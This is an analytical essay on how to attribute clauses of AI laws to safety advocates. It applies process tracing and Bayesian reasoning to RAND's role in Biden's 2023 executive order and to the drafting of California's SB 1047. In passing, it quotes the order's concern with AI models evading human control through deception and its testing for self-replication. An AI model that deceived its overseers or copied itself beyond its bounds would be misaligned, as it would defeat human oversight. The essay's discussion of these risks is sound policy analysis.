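# Which Provisions of Enacted AI Laws Came from Safety Advocates

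## How a clause of a law is traced to its author

Since 2023 several governments have adopted rules for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and then a narrower bill, SB 53, which he signed in 2025. New York has the RAISE Act, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Over the same years a number of organisations, mostly non-profits, campaigned for such rules because they believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their supporters credit them with writing parts of the new laws, and their critics accuse them of it.

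Claims about who wrote a clause are hard to check, as SB 53 shows. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that California's senators received for their last vote on the bill, lists three outside groups under "SOURCE": Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Nothing in its thirteen pages connects any of these groups to the wording of any clause, and it does not identify who wrote the paragraph on whistleblowers, for example. In the same document, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, credits a report by an expert working group that Newsom set up after his veto. Secure AI Project credits the same report in a letter that the analysis reprints.

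### Sponsors and safety advocates

The word "sponsor" means different things in different legislatures. In Congress and in New York, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act is therefore a politician, and the label doesn't show whether an outside group was involved. California calls that legislator the author and uses "sponsor" for the bill's "source". *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) defines a California sponsor as the person or group who brought the bill's idea or its language to the legislator. A bill's analysis therefore lists a group that suggested a one-sentence idea in the same way as a group that supplied finished text.

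Lobbyists disagree about what sponsoring a bill involves. Steve Smith of the California Labor Federation told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that his organisation works closely with the bill's author and helps to run a public campaign. David Wolfe of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association says sponsorship means "we take ownership". State law does not require a legislator to list a sponsor. Listing is mostly a matter of custom, which is strong enough that a bill analysis from the 2001–02 session lists the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company. Still, KCET's *Do California Lawmakers Actually Write Our Laws?* gives several reasons a sponsor may go unlisted: legislators may rewrite a group's bill before the session opens, or may prefer not to name an unpopular group, and staff may leave the line blank.

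In the 2013–14 session, 67% of bills with a listed sponsor became law, compared with 43% of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*. That gap may reflect how carefully groups pick their bills as much as anything they do to help those bills pass.

A sponsor need not be a safety advocate. "Safety advocate" means an organisation outside government and the AI companies whose stated aims include reducing catastrophic risk from AI. A group's position on a particular bill does not affect whether it qualifies. SB 53 had 48 listed supporters. Some, such as the Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, have the aim in their names. Others were labour unions, a privacy group and the University of California. If lawyers for one of those unions had drafted the whistleblower clause, it would have come from organised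 labour, not from a safety advocate. A few bodies, including the RAND Corporation, are borderline cases and need to be labelled as such.

### Four things that "came from" can mean

Several people or groups can each truthfully say that the same clause came from them. Suppose a law requires AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. Medicines regulators have collected reports of adverse events for decades, so they have the strongest claim to the idea. A lawyer at a non-profit may have written the words. Someone else, perhaps a trusted professor, may have persuaded a senator to include them, and another group may have persuaded the senator to keep the clause when companies asked for its removal.

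The claims need different evidence. An early essay can establish who had an idea first, but not whether any official read it. A draft can establish who wrote the words, though drafters sometimes only write down what a legislator has already decided. Persuasion is closest to what political scientists call influence, which Dür (2008) describes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences.

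A successful defence of a clause against deletion is easy to overlook because it leaves the text unchanged. Dür makes the same point about any lobbying that only prevents a worse outcome. One of his examples is a forum of oil companies that stopped a proposed European compensation fund for oil pollution. The case study nevertheless describes the forum as not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, because the forum got what it wanted. He also warns against looking only at the period when a bill is before the legislature. A group may have done all its work before the first text existed, and a researcher who then finds no lobbying will wrongly conclude that the group had no effect. This is the usual situation for California sponsors, who by definition are involved before the bill exists.

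### Process tracing and its four tests

The usual method for such questions is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by checking whether each step between the supposed cause and the outcome left the evidence it should have. For a clause of a law, the steps are that the group wanted the clause, it told somebody with power over the text, that person responded, the text changed, and the new text matched what the group had asked for.

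Some evidence along this chain is more useful than the rest. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts it into four tests, based on whether a claim must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish the claim.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim gains a little | The claim loses a little |
| Hoop | The claim stays in play | The claim fails |
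| Smoking gun | The evidence confirms the claim | The claim loses some ground |
| Doubly decisive | The evidence confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals | The claim fails |

Campaign donations are typically weak evidence of who wrote a bill. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* (2013) reported that Jerry Hill, a California state senator, had received almost $55,000 from pharmaceutical companies and their industry groups in one election cycle. He was carrying SB 598, a health bill, and faced questions about its similarity to bills in other states. The donations make it somewhat more plausible that the industry wrote the bill. But Hill represented South San Francisco, where the biotechnology company Genentech has its headquarters, so he might well have attracted such donations and favoured such a bill even if the industry hadn't written it.

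Dates provide the hoop tests, which can rule out that a group wrote a clause but cannot prove that it did. According to the California Legislature's *A Guide for Accessing*, the state puts online the text of every bill as introduced, amended and passed, along with the committee analyses. If a clause is already in the February version and a group first contacted the office of the bill's author in April, the group did not write the clause. If the group made contact before the clause appeared, it could have written it, but so could many other people.

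A draft from an advocacy group's own files would be very strong evidence that the group wrote a clause, if the draft predates the bill and contains the same unusual wording. Few groups publish their drafts, so failing to find one weakens the claim only modestly.

Collier notes that a single piece of doubly decisive evidence is rare in social science and that researchers usually have to combine several weaker tests to reach the same strength. In a legislature, such evidence might consist of an email in which the senator's staff say they have no text on whistleblowers and ask a group for some, the group's reply with a paragraph attached, and the next printed version of the bill with that paragraph in it. Together, these documents would confirm the group as the source and rule out the staff, the other sponsors and the legislature's lawyers.

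Which kind of test a piece of evidence provides depends on what the researcher already knows. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dead racehorse trainer has a surgical knife on him. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if it is exceptionally odd for a trainer to carry one, but a straw in the wind if it is only a little odd. Similarly, a phrase shared by two texts is strong evidence of a clause's origin if almost nobody else would have used it, but proves very little if it is common among Sacramento lawyers.

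In a 2019 addendum, Collier says that rival explanations can be compatible. A safety group and an AI company may both have asked for a clause, for different reasons, and the senator may have agreed only because both did. In that case, it is a mistake to ask which of them caused the clause.

Dür also expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because lobbying often happens behind closed doors and a researcher who insists on evidence for every link will treat a missing document as a missing event. The main alternative, which political scientists call preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. According to *Studying Preference Attainment Using Spatial Models*, research on interest groups has largely converged on this approach. It captures secret influence, since a secret success still appears in the outcome. But it also credits a group with successes that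 would have happened without it, so Dür expects it to overestimate influence. Most public argument about who wrote AI law uses this method informally, by comparing a group's wish list with the finished act and counting the matches. Dür recommends using both methods and checking whether they agree.

### What shared wording can prove

Computers can measure how closely two texts match. A simple method turns each text into a list of word frequencies and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. With the frequencies written as vectors A and B, the score is A·B / (|A||B|). It is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. The score ignores word order and barely changes when a small word is added, so a clause with "shall" and the same clause with "shall not" get a score close to 1. Other programs search for long runs of identical words, which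 is closer to what a reader would call copying.

The best-known application concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft model bills together. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015) digitised nearly 1,000 leaked model bills and compared them with all state legislation introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013. They used a two-stage supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to find state bills that shared a model bill's underlying concepts or specific language. They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from the model bills, or about 0.8% of all legislation introduced and 0.7% of all legislation enacted.

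The estimate averages about 546 bills introduced and 83 enacted a year over nineteen years. *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports ALEC's own figures for 2009 as 826 introduced and 115 enacted. ALEC's figures are higher, as one would expect when an organisation counts its own successes, but the difference proves little because it compares one year with an average and the researchers could match only the model bills that had leaked.

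The design works for ALEC because the models are complete texts that existed before the bills. Where no such archive exists, a shared passage has several possible explanations besides one text copying the other. For example, both may have drawn on a third. Secure AI Project's letter on SB 53 describes some of the bill's required elements as mirroring the working group's report, and others as mirroring the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of what AI companies disclose. A reader who found the same passages in the bill and a safety group's policy paper might infer that one copied the other, when both had borrowed from the Stanford index.

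Legal drafters also deliberately reuse definitions, penalties and redaction rules from earlier acts because courts have already interpreted the wording. Senator Hill gave a related explanation for SB 598, saying that its similarities to other states' bills came from a wish for consistency in health policy.

Every California bill passes through the legislature's lawyers, who may rewrite a group's draft so heavily that its author would hardly recognise the wording. This hides some real borrowings. KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* reported that the same lawyers also draft bills unofficially for interest groups, at public expense. A group's proposal can therefore read like official prose from the start, and two texts can resemble each other only because the same office drafted them.

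Another, more mundane mistake is comparing the wrong versions of a bill. The floor analysis of SB 53 begins by saying that developers will report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Two pages later, the statement from Wiener's office says they will report to the Attorney General. The statement evidently describes an earlier text, and the analyst reprinted it unchanged. A researcher who relied on the quoted letters to describe the final bill would credit their writers with provisions that had been removed.

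### Putting numbers on it

Some methodologists think that the four named tests are a detour. For Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, evidence supports a claim to a greater or lesser degree, and sorting it into types adds nothing. They work from Bayes' rule instead. In its odds form the rule is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

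The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true.

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher puts the odds that a certain group wrote a clause at 1:2, a probability of one in three. The researcher then sees that the bill analysis lists the group as a sponsor. Groups that write clauses are often sponsors, but so are groups that write nothing, so assume the listing is 1.5 times as likely if the group wrote the clause. The odds become 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the probability is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. Next the researcher finds an earlier draft by the group with the same unusual wording. If that is 20 times as likely when the group wrote the clause, the odds rise to 0.75 × 20 = 15, and the probability to 15/16, or 94%.

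The sponsor listing raised the estimate by about ten percentage points, leaving it below 50 percent. The draft accounted for nearly all of the total increase. Fairfield and Charman like to express the strength of evidence in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio), so that people can judge it as they judge loudness. The listing is worth 1.8 decibels, less than the smallest change in volume a listener would notice, and the draft is worth 13. Evidence they would call decisive is worth around 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one.

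Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, once we know whether the group wrote the clause, the sponsor listing does not make the draft any more or less likely. It probably does make the draft more likely, because sponsors see unfinished texts. A sponsor that wrote nothing may have the senator's working draft on file, dated earlier than the printed bill, and may have pasted a paragraph of it into its own document. If this lowers the ratio for the draft from 20 to 5, the final probability falls from 94% to 79%.

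The ratio depends just as much on who else could have written the clause. In Fairfield and Charman's illustration, detectives find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove means little if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it, but a great deal if the only other suspect is a stranger. A fellow sponsor of a bill is like the former spouse, because it has access to the same shared documents. A researcher should therefore compare the group separately with the fellow sponsor and with the senator's staff, instead of with a vague "somebody else".

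Nobody can measure these ratios for a real clause. Fairfield and Charman concede that the numbers involve a good deal of arbitrariness, and other scholars have doubted whether the exercise is worth the effort. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) try to answer those doubts in *Understanding Bayesianism*. The arithmetic is most useful for showing where two people who disagree about a clause differ in their reasoning.

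### Three grades of evidence, and the witnesses behind them

Three broad labels suit the AI laws better than invented percentages. The strongest, *documented drafting*, means that a dated draft or a named participant shows that a group wrote the words. The middle label, *documented request*, means that a group asked for the clause in a dated letter, comment or testimony before the clause appeared in the text. The weakest, *match only*, means that the clause fits what a group wanted but nothing links the group to the text.

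A documented request passes the hoop test of timing and shows that the group tried to persuade someone. It doesn't show that the attempt worked, since several others may have asked for the same thing. A match between a clause and a group's position, without a documented request, is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, however close the match. Claims of capture usually rest on this kind of evidence. Dissent's *States For Sale*, a review of Gordon Lafer's book on corporate lobbying, faults him for attributing any bill that achieves business-friendly aims to lobbyists. Critics of the AI laws can make the same mistake by attributing any bill that mentions catastrophic risk to safety advocates.

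The top grade has a weakness, because it relies on the word of participants, who all have reasons to distort their accounts. Advocates claim credit because they need members and donors. One ALEC newsletter called the group a "good investment" for companies because of its legislative successes. Dür notes that groups sometimes play down their part instead, for fear of provoking a counter-lobby. Opponents exaggerate a group's power, either to stir up a backlash or because they are sincerely pessimistic. In European trade policy, business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations, which complain about the power of business. Officials like to appear independent. Senator Hill said of SB 598, "Nobody handed me a bill", and credited the legislature's lawyers with writing it. He may well have been right, but a senator who had received a bill from a drug company would have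 had good reason to say the same.

In such cases, Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this person said X", never as X itself, and asking how likely the person would be to say it if the rival account were true. For example, Wiener's office and the sponsors agree that SB 53 grew out of the working group's report. The report may be the origin of much of the bill. But they also needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 and commissioned the report, so they would probably have praised the report even if little of the bill came from it.

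Testimony counts most when it goes against the witness's own interest. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator and later the state's governor, gave up credit he could have kept when he recalled that he used to bring ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

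## Biden's 2023 executive order and the RAND Corporation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In December, Politico reported that staff of the RAND Corporation had drafted parts of it. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that has worked on US national security for 75 years. It is a borderline safety advocate. Most of its work has nothing to do with AI, but in 2023 it accepted millions of dollars for research on severe AI risks, and its leaders argued in Congress for rules to reduce those risks.

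An executive order leaves less of a public record than a bill. White House staff draft it and agencies comment on it in private, and the public sees only the final text. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a clause was already in the draft when a particular group contacted the drafters.

### What section 4 required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects as varied as visas, labour rights and privacy. Section 4 sets the rules on severe risks, and its main duties apply to "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear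 weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing such a model or intended to. A company had to describe its training plans and how it protected training from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy) and how it kept them safe. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication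 or propagation".

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

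The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government what they were doing about safety and security, but section 4 did not require the developers of these models to meet a security standard, pass a test or obtain a licence.

Section 4 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. It required the White House science office to draw up a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen both sequences and buyers. The framework would only "encourage" sellers to screen, but agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy from sellers who followed it.

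### The evidence that RAND drafted parts of it

Nearly everything known about RAND's drafting comes from the Politico article by Brendan Bordelon, who drew on a recording of a RAND meeting. In a letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) summarising the article, Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson afterwards described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported a larger role, saying that RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4.

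Matheny's remark is good evidence because he made it before the order was public and before he had critics to answer, though the head of an organisation has some reason to play up its importance to staff. The spokesperson was responding to an unflattering article and had every reason to play down RAND's part, but still conceded that RAND had made recommendations. RAND therefore almost certainly contributed something to the order before Biden signed it. "Recommendations" and "drafts" may even describe the same document, if the recommendations included proposed wording. But nobody has published a RAND draft, and neither Matheny nor the spokesperson is on record naming a clause that came from RAND.

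Cruz's letter of 13 September 2024 is not independent of Bordelon's article as evidence of RAND's role in drafting the order. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee, wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in the drafting, though much of his letter is about online censorship and Kamala Harris, who was running for president. His footnotes cite Politico for Matheny's admission, the spokesperson's reply and the "substantial" drafts. For the drafts, they also cite a question-and-answer page that RAND published in March 2024. On money, appointments and policy views, he cites primary documents: Anthropic's announcement of its oversight trust, on which Matheny sat, as well as grant pages, the website of a fellowship programme and Alstott's Senate testimony.

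Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September 2024. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his other requests, which included the names of staff and a list of meetings. A full answer might well show who wrote what, but it is unclear whether RAND ever gave one. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That fits poorly with Matheny's remark before the signing but doesn't contradict it, since he spoke of RAND's help, which others there may have given.

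Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre on biological threats, said in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or aware of it. He said their work might have indirectly influenced its non-security parts. He complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone", because giving policymakers research and analysis is what RAND ordinarily does.

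### Alstott's six recommendations beside the text

The easiest of Cruz's claims to check is that the order "captures all six" recommendations from Alstott's testimony. Alstott (2023) gave this testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 contains | Match |
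|---|---|---|
| Owners report large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips), secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second; planned rules make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models; no security duty for clusters | Close on reporting, partial on customers, none on security |
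| Developers must guard powerful models against theft; the threshold could be 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations report how they guard training and weights; no minimum standard | Same number, weaker duty |
| Independent assessment before training, during it and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers report their own red-team results; NIST writes testing guidance; nobody can hold a model back | Weak |
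| A safe harbor in which companies and government share safety problems | No safe harbor | None |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must know their customers | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers; federally funded buyers must use sellers who follow it | Partial |
| Mandatory screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) | The same framework covers sequence screening; no length threshold | Partial |

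Cruz is wrong if "captures" means that Biden did what Alstott asked. Section 4 covers five of the six subjects, each in a weaker form, and omits the safe harbor. The order falls furthest short of Alstott's request on independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, because Biden left the testing to the companies.

The weaker wording is not strong evidence against RAND's involvement, however. Alstott was advising Congress, which can create new powers, while a president can use only the powers Congress has already granted. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023), records Alstott telling senators that no part of government had clear authority over an AI that was predictably going to get millions of people killed, and that somebody needed to create that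 authority. RAND staff drafting an order under existing law might well have ended up with reporting duties like those in section 4.

The order's numbers are a better test of Alstott's influence than its subjects, because many people were worried about the same subjects. The evidence from the numbers is mixed. The order's threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, was higher than his example of 10,000 chips. Each chip would have had to perform 10^16 operations per second to reach it, more than any AI chip on sale in 2023 could. His testimony does not include the biological threshold of 10^23 operations, although biosecurity was the danger he discussed most. He also does not mention models that deceive their overseers, the part of the order's definition closest to what safety advocates in particular fear.

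That leaves 10^26, which is in both texts. Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system made before. Someone who wanted a power of ten just above the existing models could have chosen the same figure independently. But negotiators of the EU's AI Act, looking at the same models a few weeks later, settled on 10^25. The shared number makes a common source more likely, but that source could be RAND, the White House or somebody who had talked to both.

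### Did the testimony come first?

Alstott testified on 19 September, 41 days before the order, so his testimony counts as a documented request for the clauses that match it. But 41 days is a short time to prepare an order that gave work to a large part of the federal government, and the White House had said in July 2023 that it was preparing one, so a draft almost certainly existed when he testified. If Politico is right about RAND's written contributions, Alstott may have been telling senators in public what he had already told the White House in private. In that case, the testimony didn't cause any of the clauses, even though RAND wrote some of them.

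He did not mention a coming order in his opening statement. The written version included the figure of 10^26, but when he delivered it aloud he spoke only of models several times larger than any in existence. Anyone who took the number from the hearing therefore got it from the written version.

RAND's earlier requests are more useful for establishing the timeline. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee on 8 March that the government should consider requirements for tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He testified more than seven months before the order, early enough to have shaped a first draft. He also suggested a regulatory framework for AI, but gave no compute threshold.

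Alstott went further in a private email in April. Politico's earlier article on this network, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that he sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. Dür warned researchers not to miss this sort of early, unpublished lobbying. But the order does not include the proposal's central demand, a licence for advanced AI.

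### Other places the clauses could have come from

The order itself indicates another source for some of the matches. The passage on cloud customers takes its definitions from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. Biden's staff extended that policy to AI training. Similarly, the clause on synthetic DNA requires officials to build on existing government guidance where appropriate. RAND may have suggested either extension, but officials who knew the earlier policies could have thought of it themselves.

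Another possible source of the reporting duties is the set of voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Nevo pointed out to VentureBeat that these already included securing model weights. The companies had also promised to test for biological and cyber dangers, the effects of tool use, and self-replication, the same four subjects on which the order required interim test results. The simplest explanation for the order's list is that White House staff turned the companies' existing promises into a duty to report. This doesn't show who suggested those subjects for the commitments.

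Earlier published proposals also complicate the attribution. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published twelve tentative ideas for US AI policy. They included tracking advanced chips, licensing large clusters, security and testing requirements for developers, and an antitrust safe harbor for companies that cooperate on safety. The list contained some form of the first four of Alstott's six recommendations, five months before he made them. In July researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, and others proposed registration and reporting requirements for frontier models.

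GovAI fits the definition of a safety advocate better than RAND does, and Open Philanthropy was the main funder of such groups. If Alstott and the White House both drew on work of this kind, more of the credit for section 4 belongs to safety advocates as a whole and less to RAND. The public evidence shows only that the two proposals match section 4, since no document shows a White House official using either one.

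Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI in 2023, had directed a university project on AI and cybersecurity. He and his colleagues could have written section 4 without help, and they decided what went into it no matter who supplied the first draft.

### Money and staff

Much of the argument about RAND concerns its funding. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns.

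Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a grant record from the couple's own foundation, lists a $5.5 million gift to RAND in April 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October, part of which went to a centre for China studies and to RAND's graduate school. Politico reported a further $10 million in May for biosecurity. The three gifts total $26 million in one year, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Politico gave a lower total, just over $15 million, because it counted only the April and May gifts. Cruz's figure of $16 million matches the sum of the April and October gifts.

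RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, denied that the money affected its recommendations and said that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". The October gift, at least, is very unlikely to have paid for drafting the order, because Biden signed it the same month.

The staffing links came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows in 2022, and Matheny sat on its board. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported current and former AI fellows in Senate offices, in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND. It reported none in the White House or the Commerce Department, the two offices that mattered most for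 section 4. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and doesn't screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But in an August 2022 document, it invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also saying that it valued ideological diversity.

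More personnel records came out in April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows, from papers released under the Freedom of Information Act, how Buchanan entered government. Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, hired him from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. Matheny had been its founding director, and Open Philanthropy provided almost all its money. Buchanan was hired under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not the think tank's donors, covered the cost.

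Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule in taking the job and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautions that such ties don't show that a think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. The hiring took place more than a year before the order, and the article connects Buchanan with the restriction on chip exports to China, not with any clause of section 4.

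Links like these make it somewhat more plausible that RAND was involved, because Matheny and Alstott had recently worked in the White House and people there would have read a draft from them. But the links are poor evidence of who wrote a particular sentence. Nevo said that effective altruists were until recently among the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field has probably dealt with them. If he is right, the order's drafters would have had such connections whether or not RAND wrote any of it, and finding them should barely change anyone's estimate of whether RAND did.

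Cruz also suggested that the order served AI companies with ties to RAND, including Anthropic. Disagreement over licensing complicates that theory. Alstott and Matheny both recommended licences for advanced AI, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them in June 2023 because the idea "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's Sam Altman supported them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licences would entrench the few companies able to comply with them. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules aimed only at frontier models would burden those companies and spare their smaller rivals. Biden's order didn't include a licensing requirement.

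### What outlived the order

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the duty to report to the Commerce Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some tasks in Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI resemble those in Biden's, but the newer order relies on voluntary oversight of frontier models.

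The number 10^26 has lasted better, though Biden's staff wrote it as a stopgap. Under the Federal Register text, it applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions and began to update them regularly. State legislators then used it in their bills. California's SB 1047 included it from its introduction in February 2024, and amendments later added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 kept the number in its definition of a frontier model and dropped the cost test. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, included both the number and a cost test.

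The wording of the state bills shows that their drafters took the threshold from Biden's order or from a text based on it. Alstott wrote only "operations", while the order has "integer or floating-point operations". The longer phrase closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise do part of the arithmetic in whole numbers and leave it out of the count. Both Californian bills repeat that phrase, and New York's gives integer and floating-point operations as examples of what to count. Alstott's written testimony is the earliest dated statement of the figure with a known link to the order, but he may have taken it from someone else, as researchers outside RAND were discussing compute thresholds that summer.

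## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the text it supplied

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes, and would have let California's Attorney General sue those that didn't. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Legislators in California and New York later reused its clauses, some nearly word for word, so anyone who wrote part of SB 1047 may also have written part of a later law.

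The bill is much better documented than Biden's executive order. Committee staff published long analyses of it in April and June 2024 that quoted letters from supporters and opponents, and someone who worked on the text described the drafting in an interview.

### Who turned an outline into a bill

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, began with SB 294, an "intent bill" he published in September 2023. An intent bill announces what a legislator plans to do and has no legal effect. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, AI companies would "practice responsible scaling". They would test their most advanced models rigorously, tell the state how they planned to respond to any dangers, and face liability for damage they could have foreseen. GovTech reported that the outline also included a state agency to oversee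 the companies and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

The outline gave little technical detail. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that it didn't define a "frontier" model. According to MeriTalk, Wiener called the outline a framework to develop over the following months with researchers, industry leaders and security experts.

People worried about catastrophic risk had talked to Wiener before he published the bill. He was discussing AI safety as early as March 2023, according to *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*, a film-maker's notes on the bill's history. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blogger who supported the bill recalls that his former girlfriend explained the risk to Wiener in the senator's office. These conversations may have led to the bill, but they aren't evidence of who wrote it.

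The best source on how Senator Wiener's outline became a bill is Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the non-profit research group Center for AI Safety. Calvin told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that Wiener published the outline and then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. Wiener contacted the Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which became the bill's three sponsors. Calvin said the groups put "additional technical meat on the bones" of the senator's intentions, while Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to be sure he agreed with the approach.

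The dates fit this account. SB 294 did not define the models it would cover. The sponsors joined during the next five months, and when Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, it included a definition and detailed duties for developers and cloud companies.

Calvin's statement counts as documented drafting only for Wiener's office and the three groups collectively, because he didn't say who wrote which clause. He had reason to claim credit, since many of the podcast's listeners share his concerns about AI, but also to play down his part, since opponents were already portraying the bill as his organisation's work.

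Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile article, makes the stronger claim that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name". This goes too far, because Wiener's outline already included the testing duty, the state agency and the computing cluster when he went looking for sponsors. Hendrycks's group could still have influenced the outline, as Wiener had been talking to people about AI safety for months. But Pirate Wires also quotes Calvin as saying that the centre created the Action Fund after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, which suggests that he was looking for help at least as much as the group was looking for a legislator.

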